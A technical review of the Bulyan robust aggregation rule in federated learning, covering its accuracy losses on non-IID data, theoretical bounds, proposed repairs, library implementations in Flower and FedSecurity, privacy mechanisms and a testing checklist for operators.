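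Some recent results reported for Bulyan are for a different rule, Multi-Krum. *Improving (α,f)-Byzantine Resilience in Federated Learning via layerwise aggregation and cosine distance* (García-Márquez, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2025) defines Bulyan as averaging the five updates with the lowest Krum scores, with no trimming. *Resilient Federated Chain* (2026) defines it the same way. The 2025 paper reports tests without attackers, in which a model had to recognise whether celebrities in photographs were smiling. Its version of Bulyan reached 91.0% when the photographs were spread evenly over the clients, and 81.0% when each client held photographs of one celebrity. The drop is still relevant to Bulyan's first filter, but the paper gives no result for plain averaging, so some of the drop may come from the data being harder to learn from.

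### Is the problem specific to Bulyan?

Bagdasaryan and colleagues objected in 2018 that rules of this kind assume IID data, an assumption that is "explicitly false" for federated learning. Federated learning is meant to learn from data that differ between participants, and a rule that discards unusual updates works against that. They named Krum rather than Bulyan, but *SpectralKrum* (2025) similarly argues that Bulyan inherits Krum's sensitivity to the spread of non-IID updates.

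Filters that don't compare distances between updates can also have this weakness. *Receiver-Domain Behavioral Probing for Backdoor-Resilient Federated GPS Spoofing Detection in UAV Networks* (2026) describes a server that runs each client's model on test inputs and flags models that do unusually badly. With IID data, it flagged every malicious update. When clients' proportions of genuine and fake signals differed mildly, it flagged only 8% of malicious updates, and when they differed moderately, it flagged none. In the mild case, a stricter threshold raised detection to 38.9%, but the server then also flagged 11.8% of honest updates.

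Theory explains why no rule can avoid the problem entirely. Let δ be the malicious share of the clients, and let ζ² be the average squared distance of the honest clients' true gradients from their mean. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any training algorithm there are cases in which the final model x satisfies

E‖∇L(x)‖² ≥ c · δζ²,

where L is the honest clients' average error and c is a positive constant. The gradient would be zero at the best model, so the bound means that training stops short of it, however long it runs.

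A model with one parameter shows why. Suppose each client's error is half the squared distance between the parameter and the client's preferred value. Most clients prefer 0, but a share δ of them report that they prefer K. There are two possibilities:

1. The minority is malicious, and the best value is 0.
2. Everyone is honest, and the best value is the average, δK.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so in one of them its answer is wrong by at least δK/2. In this model the gradient equals the distance from the best value, so the squared gradient is at least δ²K²/4. In the second case ζ² = δ(1 − δ)K², so δ²K²/4 equals δζ²/(4(1 − δ)), which is at least δζ²/4. For example, if one of ten clients reports 10 and the rest report 0, the best value is 1 if that client is honest and 0 if it isn't, so the server can't guarantee an error below 0.5.

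Protection has a drawback even when every client is honest, as in the second case. A server that ignores the minority to guard against an attack also ignores a minority whose data are genuine.

The bound doesn't explain all of Bulyan's losses, because a rule can do worse than the bound requires. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) writes the bound as a constant times (f/n) · G², where G² limits the same variation as ζ². It also proves that training with exact gradients brings the squared gradient down to about 4κG², where κ is the rule's robustness coefficient. Krum's coefficient stays above a fixed constant even when very few clients are malicious. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, the unavoidable error is on the order of G²/1,000, but Krum's guarantee is only on the order of G². The paper's list of coefficients doesn't include Bulyan. The crude bound derived earlier,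 κ* ≤ 240 for 39 clients and f = 9, would allow a squared gradient of 960G², which is too loose to be informative.

The lower bound also describes the worst case, which a large model may avoid. If one model can fit every honest client's data, all their gradients shrink to zero at the same point, and the differences between them disappear as training goes on. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the best model despite attackers, provided that

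(average squared distance of honest gradients from their mean) ≤ B² · ‖∇L‖², with B² < 1/(60cδ).

Here c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. If c is 1 and 10% of clients are malicious, B must be below about 0.41, so honest gradients can typically differ from their mean by at most about 41% of the mean's length. Clients that each hold a single class are unlikely to meet that condition early in training. The theorem also requires an aggregation rule whose error shrinks as the share of attackers falls. Krum meets this requirement only if the server mixes the updates first, and the paper doesn't prove that Bulyan meets it.

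*Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) calls existing guarantees for non-IID data "extremely conservative" and notes that experiments often contradict them. Özfatura and colleagues measured a small loss without attackers, which fits this view. But the hybrid attack succeeded with the same data, so a small loss without attackers doesn't mean the filter will withstand an attack.

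## Which changes make the filter harder to pass?

Attackers get past Bulyan by staying within the normal spread of honest updates and pushing the model in the same direction every round. Some changes narrow that spread, some keep more honest values in the final average, and others give the server information that it can't get by comparing updates. Several greatly raise accuracy under attack, but most of the evidence concerns attacks that ruin a model's overall accuracy rather than backdoors.

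### Averaging each client's gradients over time

With client momentum, an honest client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one. In round t, it computes

mₜ = β · mₜ₋₁ + (1 − β) · gₜ,

where gₜ is the new gradient and β is a number between 0 and 1, often 0.9. Sampling errors change from round to round and partly cancel out, while the true gradient changes more slowly. If the true gradient didn't change at all, the variance of an honest update would fall to (1 − β)/(1 + β) of its original size. For β = 0.9 that is one nineteenth, the same as if the client used 19 times as much data per round.

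Some versions of momentum leave out the factor 1 − β, which is why El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2021) describe their method as increasing the variance while reducing its ratio to the gradient's length. With β = 0.9, the variance grows about fivefold and the squared length of the gradient grows a hundredfold, so the ratio falls to about one nineteenth of its original value.

The clients have to apply momentum themselves, because momentum at the server would only smooth Bulyan's output after malicious values had passed the filters. If the server took a plain average instead, it would make no difference whether the clients or the server applied momentum.

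Momentum makes it easier to meet the noise condition in Bulyan's proof, but a typical momentum coefficient β is not enough. With 39 clients and f = 9, the noise has to be less than about one eighteenth of the gradient's length. If a client's noise is as large as the gradient, β would have to be about 0.994 to meet the condition. The running average would then span more than 150 rounds and include gradients computed on a quite different model.

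El Mhamdi and colleagues tested client momentum in 736 training configurations, covering six defences and two attacks, and ran each five times. One attack was ALIE, and the other sent a reversed and rescaled copy of the honest clients' average. Where an attack had lowered the best accuracy by at least 20%, momentum consistently raised it, and in more than 60% of those cases momentum recovered at least 20%. These figures pool the six defences, so they don't show how much Bulyan itself gained.

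Bulyan's original proof doesn't cover momentum. According to *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum* (2025), the guarantees for Krum and Bulyan assume that honest updates are independent and unbiased estimates of the gradient. Momentum is a running average that includes old gradients, so it lags behind the current gradient.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, solved this problem with a different proof. They show that honest clients' momentums move closer together as training goes on, which leaves attackers less room. Their theorem applies to any aggregation rule F for which

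‖F − honest average‖ ≤ λ · (largest distance between two honest updates).

They list λ for several rules but not for Bulyan. The crude bound derived earlier, κ* ≤ 8(n − f), implies that Bulyan qualifies with λ ≤ 2√(n − f). For 39 clients and f = 9, that is about 11, compared with 2.2 for their variant of Krum and 3.3 for the trimmed mean. Training with Bulyan and momentum therefore converges without the old noise condition, although the guaranteed rate is slower for larger λ.

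The theorem assumes that all honest clients draw their data from the same distribution. Momentum cancels errors that change between rounds, but not differences that persist, such as those between two hospitals' patients. Clients also have to take part regularly. If the server samples 10 of 100 clients per round, a client's previous gradient is on average ten rounds old.

Momentum alone did not protect Bulyan from ALIE. In experiments by Özfatura and colleagues, all honest clients used momentum with β = 0.9, and accuracy under Bulyan still fell to 47.1%. ALIE scales its shift to the spread of the honest clients' updates, so momentum makes the shift smaller by reducing that spread, but the shift still points the same way in every round. There is no run without momentum to compare against, so it isn't clear how much worse the result would have been.

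Newer methods reduce the variance further. *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication via Double Momentum* (2026) applies momentum twice and adds another variance-reduction step. In its tests, this kept the variance of honest messages low even after training had converged. Eight of the 20 clients were malicious, twice as many as Bulyan can tolerate.

A better optimiser helps less when training is under attack than when it isn't. Muon, for example, orthogonalises the momentum so that a few directions don't dominate the step. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), switching from ordinary gradient steps to Muon raised Krum's accuracy from 16.8% to 54.9% when no one attacked, but only from 15.3% to 22.7% when attackers sent reversed copies of the honest average.

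### Mixing each update with its neighbours

Allouah and colleagues designed nearest-neighbour mixing for non-IID data. Before applying its usual rule, the server replaces every update xᵢ with

yᵢ = (1/(n − f)) · Σ xᵢ:ⱼ, summed over j = 1, …, n − f,

where xᵢ:ⱼ is the j-th nearest update to xᵢ, counting xᵢ itself as the first.

In the example with seven clients and f = 1, each mixture averages six updates. When the malicious client sends M (1.0, 5.0), the six updates nearest to each honest update, counting itself, are the six honest ones, so all six honest mixtures equal the honest average, (1.0, 1.033). M's mixture averages M with five honest updates, which gives (0.983, 1.717). Bulyan then returns exactly the honest average.

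When the malicious client instead sends the quiet update (1.05, 1.05), that update is among the six nearest neighbours of every client, so each mixture includes it with a weight of one sixth. Every vector that reaches the filter is then made mostly of honest updates, so the version of Bulyan with the shorter selection can't return the malicious update itself, as it did without mixing.

The same happens in larger networks. With 25 clients and f = 5, each mixture averages 20 updates, at most five of them malicious, so a small shift shared by all five shrinks to about a quarter of its size before it reaches the filter. Without mixing, Bulyan can let the whole shift through. Mixing therefore dilutes small shifts about as much as a plain average does, while leaving distant updates out of the honest clients' mixtures.

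Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing reduces the variance of the honest inputs by a factor of order f/n. For rules such as Krum and the median, it also lowers the robustness coefficient from a constant to order f/n, which is the best possible. With one attacker among 1,000 clients, Krum's guaranteed error on non-IID data falls from order G² to order G²/1,000, where G² is an upper bound on how much the clients' gradients differ.

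They did not analyse Bulyan. Their argument works only if a coefficient stays bounded as the number of clients grows, and the crude bound for Bulyan, 8(n − f), keeps growing. Mixing probably helps Bulyan too, but this is based on calculations like the ones above.

An older method, bucketing, averages clients' updates in random groups and passes the group averages to the filter. Allouah and colleagues object that it reduces variance only on average and weakens the worst-case guarantee. It also suits Bulyan badly because it leaves fewer inputs, whereas nearest-neighbour mixing leaves the number unchanged. Grouping 25 clients in pairs gives 13 inputs. Five malicious clients could contaminate five of these, but Bulyan can tolerate only two. To tolerate five, it would need 45 clients.

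Mixing doesn't keep Bulyan from filtering out honest clients with unusual data. Suppose again that three of 23 hospitals treat a disease the others never see, and f = 5. Each mixture averages 18 updates, and the 18 nearest to an ordinary hospital's update will usually all come from the 20 hospitals that don't see the disease. Information about the disease then reaches only the three hospitals' own mixtures, which Bulyan is likely to discard.

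### Clipping values instead of discarding them

Özfatura and colleagues blame Bulyan's weakness against ALIE on the honest values it discards, and propose replacing the trimming with clipping. For each parameter, the server sets aside the f highest and f lowest values and uses the smallest and largest of the rest as limits. It then moves every value outside the limits to the nearest limit and averages all the values. For example, if f = 1 and the values are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 5.0, clipping changes the 5.0 to 1.1 and returns 1.04, while Bulyan drops the 5.0 and the 1.1 and returns 1.0.

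Clipping was tried both before Multi-Krum and after it, where Bulyan trims. The table shows the model's accuracy with 25 clients, five of them malicious.

| Data | Attack | Bulyan | Multi-Krum, then clipping | Clipping, then Multi-Krum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IID | ALIE | 47.1% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| IID | Hybrid | 31.3% | 41.2% | 53.9% |
| IID | Min-Sum | 41.1% | 48.1% | 82.9% |
| IID | Min-Max | 67.2% | 50.0% | 70.0% |
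| Non-IID | ALIE | 34.7% | 55.4% | 30.4% |
| Non-IID | Hybrid | 9.9% | 18.5% | 64.8% |
| Non-IID | Min-Sum | 21.6% | 38.1% | 52.1% |
| Non-IID | Min-Max | 82.2% | 82.6% | 44.7% |

With IID data, clipping instead of trimming after Multi-Krum raised accuracy by 25.5 points against ALIE but lowered it by 17.2 points against Min-Max. Accuracy fell against Min-Max because that attack sends larger shifts, which trimming removes but clipping keeps in the average at the limit. Against ALIE, the trimmed mean without Krum had already reached 72.8%, so clipping seems only to recover the accuracy Bulyan lost by adding Krum.

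Attackers can also influence the limits. If Krum selects 15 updates, five of them malicious, the limits for each parameter are the sixth and tenth values in ascending order. When the attackers shift their values only slightly upward, the tenth value is often malicious, and the server then lowers the higher honest values to match it.

Clipping updates before applying Multi-Krum beat Bulyan against all four attacks with IID data, but with non-IID data it lowered accuracy under the Min-Max attack by 37.5 points. This is probably because clipping shrinks oversized malicious updates to an ordinary size before Krum measures distances.

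Özfatura and colleagues found the same problem with centred clipping, which treats each update as a whole. If an update's distance from the previous round's result exceeds a limit τ, centred clipping shortens that distance to τ. With non-IID data, Multi-Krum reached 86.9% under the Min-Max attack on its own, but only 43.0% after centred clipping.

A method called GAS gave more consistent gains. It splits each update into many short pieces (1,000 in these tests), runs a rule such as Bulyan on each piece, and measures how far every client's pieces are from the results. The server then averages the n − f whole updates that are closest overall.

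With IID data, GAS built on Bulyan did better than Bulyan alone under all ten attacks. Its accuracy was 81.1% under ALIE, compared with 47.1% for Bulyan alone, and 52.5% under the hybrid attack, compared with 31.3%. With non-IID data, it did better under eight of the ten attacks, reaching 63.6% under ALIE. Under the other two, both versions of the hybrid attack, the model was no better than guessing.

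Much of the improvement may come from diluting the attackers' updates. GAS averages 20 whole updates here, so five attackers supply at most a quarter of what it averages. Bulyan averages only five values for a given parameter, and the attackers can supply all five.

### Changing how honest clients train

Lachnit and Karame leave Bulyan as it is and change the honest clients' learning rate, batch size and number of passes over their data. The server sends these settings to all clients before training starts. Malicious clients can ignore them, but they can't stop the honest ones from using them. Lachnit and Karame argue that a model that memorises its training data also learns a trigger more easily, so settings that help a model generalise should make it harder to backdoor.

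With no defence, the right settings lowered A3FL's backdoor accuracy by up to 20.9 percentage points. They also shortened the time it stayed above 50% by 98.6%, but clean accuracy fell by 2.9 points. Under Bulyan, the recommended settings made A3FL's backdoor fade sooner and lowered clean accuracy by about four points, but backdoor accuracy was still 86.6% while the stronger attacker was active. That 86.6% doesn't fit Lachnit and Karame's conclusion that good settings "severely cap" what an adaptive attacker can gain.

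The longer local training in these settings also makes each client do more work and, if clients' data differ, moves honest updates further apart. Momentum and mixing are meant to reduce this spread, which makes malicious updates harder to detect. There are no experiments on how the repairs work together.

### Trusted data and past behaviour

Bulyan judges an update only by comparing it with the others. A server that has a small dataset of its own can also check whether an update improves the model. Molodtsov, Medyakov and colleagues, in *Bant*, combine such a check with each client's record. In every round, the server tries out a step along each client's gradient and measures rᵢ, the amount by which the step reduces the error on the trusted data. If the error rises, rᵢ is zero. The client's new weight is

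ωᵢ,ₜ = (1 − β) · ωᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + β · rᵢ / (r₁ + … + rₙ),

and the server ignores any gradient that raised the error in that round.

Suppose four clients start with equal weights of 0.25 and β = 0.5. The first three reduce the error by 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, and the fourth, which is malicious, raises it. The new weights are 0.375, 0.292, 0.208 and 0.125. The server leaves out the fourth client's gradient, and sending identical copies of it from other clients wouldn't help the attacker. The method therefore needs only one honest client, whereas Bulyan needs more than three quarters of the clients to be honest.

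The record helps an honest client that has one bad round, but it helps attackers too. In the example, the malicious client keeps a weight of 0.125. If its next gradient reduces the error even slightly, the server will give that gradient a weight of at least 0.0625. Molodtsov and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their second method, AutoBant, drops the record and searches in each round for the weights that give the lowest error on the trusted data.

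*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses trusted data more simply. The server measures the error of each client's model on this data, sorts the clients into a low-error and a high-error group, and averages the low-error group. The server doesn't need to know f. In tests with ten clients, the method did better than Krum, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean when attackers used wrong labels, reversed their updates or added noise.

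However, each malicious client in those tests acted alone. Bulyan already handles wrong labels and reversed gradients well, but it fails to filter out small shifts that several clients coordinate. A check against trusted data may miss those shifts too. An update near the honest average contains less noise than any single honest update, so it could reduce the error more than honest updates do, despite its shift.

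Trusted data can help honest clients with unusual data only if it covers their cases. If the server's records include the rare disease, updates from the three hospitals that treat it will reduce the error on those records and receive more weight. Otherwise, those updates may look useless or harmful.

A server can also keep a history of clients' updates without having any data of its own. FoolsGold, one of the defences that Lachnit and Karame tested, gives less weight to clients whose past updates are too similar to each other. Krum does almost the opposite and favours similar updates. If a server used both, colluding attackers would have to vary their updates to avoid losing weight under FoolsGold, and would lose some of the advantage that identical copies give them in Krum. With the recommended training settings, Chameleon's backdoor accuracy under FoolsGold fell by up to 59.9 points.

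FLDetector instead checks whether each client's updates are consistent from round to round. It did badly against the hybrid attack, with accuracy of 21% for IID data and 10% for non-IID data. A consistency check detects little when attackers push steadily in one direction.

### Backdoors and attackers who adapt

| Repair | Results for Bulyan itself | Attackers' aim in the tests | Did attackers adapt to the repair? |
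|---|---|---|---|
| Client momentum (El Mhamdi and colleagues) | Pooled with other defences | Lower accuracy | No, two existing attacks |
| Nearest-neighbour mixing (Allouah and colleagues) | None | Lower accuracy | No, existing attacks |
| Clipping and GAS (Özfatura and colleagues) | Yes | Lower accuracy | No, the same attacks for every rule |
| Retuned honest clients (Lachnit and Karame) | Yes | Backdoor | Yes, they retuned their own training |
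| Error on trusted data (Kritharakis and colleagues) | None | Lower accuracy | No, each acted alone |

Min-Sum and Min-Max adjust their size in every round, but they respond to the honest updates and not to the server's defence.

An attack can do much more damage when it is adapted to the defence. LASA, a defence from 2025, keeps only the largest entries of each update and filters each layer by the length and signs of what remains. With non-IID data, accuracy under the hybrid attack was 70.3%. Özfatura and colleagues then redesigned the attack to target parameters with small values and to match the lengths and signs that pass LASA's filter, and accuracy fell to 10.8%.

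Against ALIE, centred clipping gave 82% accuracy when the shift was 0.25 standard deviations of the honest values, but only 50% when the attackers raised the shift to one standard deviation. Clipping shortened the malicious deviations but left them pointing in nearly the same direction from one round to the next.

By the same reasoning, mixing would probably have stopped the CIFAR-10 backdoor in the 2019 test. In that test, 12 of 51 clients were malicious, and a shift of 0.2σ per parameter planted a backdoor under Bulyan but not under a plain average, which diluted the shift to about 0.05σ. With mixing, Bulyan would dilute it to about 0.06σ. But the attackers could raise the shift to almost 1σ before the honest mixtures stopped including their updates, and about 0.3σ would then remain after dilution. On MNIST, a diluted shift of 0.24σ was enough for 100% backdoor accuracy.

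## What does it take to run Bulyan and to test it?

A server running Bulyan has to hold every client's update at once and compare each one with all the others. The computation is manageable even for large models, but the server has to see individual updates, which conflicts with common ways of protecting clients' privacy. Implementations of Bulyan differ between libraries, so operators need to test the version they use.

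### The cost of one round

Krum's scores depend on the distances between pairs of updates. With n clients there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. For each pair, the server does one subtraction, one squaring and one addition per parameter, or about 3d operations for a model with d parameters. The total is roughly 1.5n²d operations, or O(n²d). Doubling the number of parameters doubles the work, and doubling the number of clients roughly quadruples it.

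Bulyan runs Krum many times in a round, but the server can compute the distances between updates once and reuse them, because removing one update from the pool doesn't change the distance between any two others. The server keeps a table of distances, deletes the row and column of each update it picks, and adds up the scores again. Damaskinos and colleagues use this shortcut in AggregaThor. With 51 clients and f = 12, the server computes 1,275 distances, one for each pair of updates. Recomputing them before each of the original algorithm's 27 picks would require 19,800, more than 15 times as many.

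| Work per round, n = 51, f = 12 | 1 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Additions for a plain average | 51 million | 51 billion |
| Operations for all 1,275 distances | 3.8 billion | 3.8 trillion |
| Distances to sort for the scores, all 27 passes | 39,600 | 39,600 |
| Values to sort for the trimming | 27 million | 27 billion |
| Memory for the updates, at 4 bytes per number | 204 MB | 204 GB |

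With a billion parameters, memory and data transfer are bigger obstacles than arithmetic. A processor that does 10 trillion operations per second could compute the distances in about 0.4 seconds if the data reached it fast enough, but receiving 204 GB over a 10-gigabit connection takes at least 163 seconds. Plain averaging needs the same transfer, but the server can add each update to a running total and then delete it. Bulyan's server has to keep all 51 updates until it has finished selecting. They don't all have to be in fast memory, because a squared distance is a sum over parameters. The server can load a slice of every update, add that slice's contribution to the 1,275 distances, and move on to the next slice. After the selection, it can trim slice by slice too.

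### Measured running times

The published measurements are several years old and cover much smaller models. In the 19-client test by Damaskinos and colleagues, ordinary TensorFlow took 3 minutes and 9 seconds to reach half of its final accuracy. With f = 4, Multi-Krum took 19% longer and Bulyan took 43% longer, for a total of about four and a half minutes with Bulyan. Part of the delay came from the AggregaThor framework, which was 7% slower than TensorFlow even with plain averaging. Aggregation took 52% of the running time with Bulyan and 27% with Multi-Krum. These shares should fall for models whose gradients take longer to compute. In a test with the larger ResNet-50, both rules scaled better as clients were added.

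El-Mhamdi and colleagues timed multi-Bulyan on a single graphics card, using random vectors in place of real gradients. Running time grew roughly with the square of the number of clients. Multi-Bulyan was still faster than the median function in the machine-learning library PyTorch for up to 9 clients at 100,000 parameters and up to 15 clients at 10 million. The card's limited shared memory kept the tests below 24 clients, so the results don't show how multi-Bulyan would perform in a network of 51.

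Damaskinos and colleagues suggest that an operator could save time by using Multi-Krum alone if attackers have no more computing power than the server. They estimate that with 100 clients and a billion parameters, an attacker would need about 10²⁰ operations per step to find a harmful update that Multi-Krum accepts. Later attacks undermine this advice. ALIE, for example, needs only the average and standard deviation of the attackers' own honest updates, which take little more computation than a plain average.

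### How two libraries implement Bulyan

Flower is an open-source framework for federated learning. In Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.bulyan* (2025), the server calls Multi-Krum once and takes the n − 2f updates with the lowest scores. FedSecurity, a collection of attacks and defences for another framework, FedML, reruns Krum after picking each update. The next table compares Flower's code and FedSecurity's *bulyan_defense.py* with the 2018 algorithm.

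| | 2018 algorithm | Flower | FedSecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Krum, repeated | Multi-Krum, once | Krum, repeated |
| Distances in each score, with r updates left | r − f − 2, squared | n − f − 2, squared | r − f, not squared |
| Updates selected | n − 2f | n − 2f | n − 2f |
| Values averaged per parameter | n − 4f | n − 4f | n − 4f − 1 |
| Values averaged when n = 51, f = 12 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
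| When it checks n ≥ 4f + 3 | Requirement only | Every round, on replies received | At start-up, on the configured number |

Flower scores the updates only once, which avoids the original algorithm's problem with the last two picks. Each score includes at least 3f + 1 neighbours, and at most f − 1 of them can be copies of a malicious update. But Flower selects two more updates than El-Mhamdi and Guerraoui allow for this form of selection.

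FedSecurity avoids the same problem differently, by counting two more neighbours than the original. But while all f attackers are in the pool, each honest update's score then includes at least one distance to a malicious update, so attackers can influence the order in which Krum picks honest updates. They can also stop the server if all f of them send values around 10²¹. The code looks for the lowest score below 10²⁰, so it finds no update to pick and ends with an error. Damaskinos and colleagues call the ability to handle infinite and invalid numbers crucial against real attackers. Flower sorts such updates last and drops them if f is set correctly.

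However, Flower sets f to zero by default. With that setting, the server selects every update and averages every value, so the result is a plain average, even though the software reports that it is running Bulyan. A single client that sends an invalid number can then destroy the model.

Flower and FedSecurity also behave differently when too few clients reply. If Flower receives fewer than 4f + 3 valid replies, it logs a warning and skips aggregation for that round. With exactly 51 clients and f = 12, one malicious client can therefore block training by not replying. To continue training when f clients don't reply, the server has to ask 5f + 3 clients for updates, which is 63 in this case. FedSecurity doesn't check the number of replies during training. If 51 clients are configured but only 40 reply, it still selects 27 updates with f = 12, although 40 clients support an f of at most 9.

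Flower also calculates distances in a way that can lose precision. Flower Labs' *Source code for flwr.serverapp.strategy.multikrum* (2025) compares the clients' full models. It calculates the squared distance between two models by adding their squared lengths and subtracting twice their inner product. In exact arithmetic, this gives the same distances as comparing updates. But 32-bit numbers near 10,000 are about 0.001 apart. If a model's squared length is about 10,000 and the squared distances between honest models are about 0.001, rounding errors can change which updates the server selects.

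Other libraries need similar checks. FedEval's Bulyan function has no setting for f, only a trimming ratio and a number of clients to select. It selects one client by default, which leaves nothing to trim. According to the *Aggregators* page of the Krum library, the library's default functions check their parameters in debug mode but not in release mode, so a configuration that fails in testing could run unchecked in production.

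### Hiding updates from the server

Individual updates can reveal private data. *GISKARD* (Touat, Sabater and colleagues, 2026) cites attacks that determine whether a particular record was in the training set, and others that reconstruct training examples from gradients. Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates.

In a common version, each pair of clients agrees on a random number for every parameter. One client adds it to its value and the other subtracts it. Suppose clients A, B and C have the values 1.0, 1.1 and −40. A and B agree on 20, A and C on −30, and B and C on −15. The first client in each pair adds the number:

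- A sends 1.0 + 20 − 30 = −9.
- B sends 1.1 − 20 − 15 = −33.9.
- C sends −40 + 30 + 15 = 5.

The random numbers cancel, so the three messages add up to the true sum, −37.9. But C's message looks harmless and B's looks like the outlier. A server can compute the average of the updates from these messages, but not their Krum scores or median.

Secure aggregation within small groups is a partial solution, because the server can then apply Bulyan to the group averages. But like bucketing, it reduces the number of attackers Bulyan can tolerate. With 51 clients in groups of three, that number falls from 12 to 3.

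Clients can also run the aggregation rule jointly on encrypted or secret-shared values, so that no one sees the inputs. Sorting and comparing are very expensive in this form, and Bulyan needs both, along with all the pairwise distances. Touat and colleagues therefore use the coordinate-wise median and replace sorting with counting. To find the median for one parameter, GISKARD repeats three steps:

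1. It announces a value p in the middle of the current search range.
2. Each client answers 1 if its own value is at most p, and 0 otherwise. Small committees of clients add up the answers without revealing them, and add random noise to the total.
3. If the total is a majority, the search continues in the lower half of the range. Otherwise it continues in the upper half.

Searching from −1 to 1 with a precision of 0.001 takes 11 repetitions. A malicious client can change each count by only one, because the committees reject answers other than 0 and 1. GISKARD tolerates malicious clients if they make up less than a quarter of the total, almost the same limit as Bulyan's. Touat and colleagues tested it with up to a million participants, and the busiest participant sent nearly a thousand times less data than under the closest existing method.

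This is a private median rather than a private Bulyan, because counting works on one parameter at a time, while Krum has to combine two clients' entire updates to measure the distance between them. Losing Krum may not matter much, since trimming alone often did as well as Bulyan under attack. But a median is also vulnerable to small coordinated shifts, and hiding the updates makes those shifts harder to investigate.

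### Noise added for privacy

Clients can instead hide their data by adding random noise to their updates before sending them. The standard guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. Two numbers, ε and δ, set the limit, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. For a single training step, Guerraoui and colleagues give the standard deviation of the noise for each parameter as about

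s = (2C / bε) · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)),

where b is the number of examples in the client's batch and C is the greatest length that one example's gradient can have.

The noise is small for each parameter but large in total. With C = 1, b = 100, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.00001, s is about 0.19. In a model with 80,000 parameters, the noise has a length of about 0.19 · √80,000 = 55, while the true gradient's length is at most 1. With 39 clients and f = 9, Bulyan's proof requires the noise to be no longer than about one eighteenth of the gradient's length. Even with a gradient of length 1, a client would need batches of about 100,000 examples to meet that limit. Guerraoui and colleagues give a tighter formula that requires less noise.

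Under their weaker condition, the squared length of the gradient at which training stops has to be at least proportional to

d · ln(1/δ) / (b · m · ε),

where m is the size of the dataset. Larger models make the problem worse, while larger batches, more data and weaker privacy reduce it. A note on the paper points to a later analysis that uses a less restrictive definition of resilience, so these limits are not final.

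Noise also helps attackers because it spreads the honest updates further apart, and attackers don't have to add any to their own. GISKARD avoids this by adding noise to the counts instead of to each client's values. For one parameter with 11 repetitions and a privacy budget of ρ = 1, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.3 clients. Noise of that size could change the result with 51 clients but hardly matters with a million.

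### How to test a deployment

Before testing the filter, an operator should check that clients can't bypass it. In 2019, TensorFlow allowed any machine in a cluster to run operations on any other, so a malicious client could have overwritten the model directly. Damaskinos and colleagues had to patch TensorFlow before Bulyan could protect the model.

Some of the following measurements can be made in a live system, but others need a rehearsal in which the tester controls some clients and knows which updates are malicious. The examples assume 51 clients, of which the tester controls 12, with f = 12 and Bulyan's original settings for how many updates it selects and how many values it averages.

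In every round, the server should log the number of valid updates it received (n), the value of f, how many updates it selected, and how many values it averaged. The first two numbers show whether n ≥ 4f + 3 holds, but not whether f is at least the number of malicious clients sampled in that round.

**Logging which clients are excluded can help find attackers.** Bulyan discards 24 of 51 updates per round, so with IID data and no attack, each client should be excluded about 235 times in 500 rounds, and almost always between 200 and 270 times. A client excluded far more often may be malicious or have unusual data. A client excluded far less often is also worth checking, because ALIE's updates can be selected in every round. The distance table also reveals identical updates, which have a distance of zero, although attackers can avoid this by varying their copies slightly. Flower doesn't log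 exclusions, and its selection function receives the contents of the replies but not the senders' identities, so an operator has to change the aggregation code to record which clients were excluded.

**Measure the malicious share after each stage.** The tester's clients make up 24% of those received. If their share of the 27 selected updates is higher than that, Krum is favouring them. For the final average, the share is

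(1 / βd) · Σₖ (number of malicious values among the β averaged for parameter k).

A small share can still do harm if the shift is large, so the tester should also measure what fraction of the shift reaches the model. If G is the server's result, H the average of the honest updates and v the attackers' shift, that fraction is about ⟨G − H, v⟩ / ‖v‖². With plain averaging, it would be 24% here. The library named Krum documents a function on its Krum page that reports the share of malicious updates Multi-Krum selects, but its Bulyan page documents no equivalent.

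**The tester should measure backdoor accuracy as well as clean accuracy.** They should add the trigger only to images outside the attacker's target class, and record backdoor accuracy before the attack begins, as a baseline. They should keep measuring until training ends, because users receive the final model. This test covers only the triggers the tester has thought of.

**The test should include an attacker who knows the rule.** The attacker should have the server's code and the value of f, and should try shifting its updates by several different amounts, since a small change in the amount can determine whether Krum accepts an update. For backdoors, the attacker should also train its update to stay close to the honest ones. *ByzFL* (2025), an open-source library for testing robust federated learning, can simulate clients with different data, and C4DT's page on it lists ALIE, mimic and reversed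 updates among its attacks. The page's list of aggregation rules doesn't mention Bulyan, so the tester may have to add it.

A test should run the attack from the first round as well as near the end. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that ALIE succeeds only after a model has nearly converged, and that a server can avoid the damage by stopping early and keeping the best version. But in Baruch and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, the server did keep the best version, and the model trained with Bulyan still lost about half its accuracy.

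**Tests should compare Bulyan with a plain average and with Multi-Krum.** Each rule needs several runs, with the same data, random seeds and training settings for honest clients as the others. The attacker should adapt to each rule, including the plain average. A run without attackers shows how much Bulyan itself lowers accuracy.

Comparing Bulyan with Multi-Krum in Flower requires two adjustments. Flower's Multi-Krum selects only one update by default, which makes it Krum, so the tester should set it to select more. It then weights each update by the number of examples the client says it used, whereas Bulyan gives equal weight to every value it averages. If Multi-Krum selects 36 honest clients that each report 100 examples and one attacker that reports a million, the attacker's update gets 99.6% of the weight. The tester should therefore make all clients report the same number, or Multi-Krum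 will look worse for a reason unrelated to its filter.

The next table shows how the main failures would appear in the logs.

| What the logs show | Likely failure |
|---|---|
| "Number of malicious nodes: 0" when Flower starts | The server is running a plain average |
| Repeated warnings about insufficient replies, with accuracy unchanged | Too few clients reply, and the server is skipping rounds |
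| Fewer updates than configured, but no warning | The server checks only its settings, and the guarantee may not hold |
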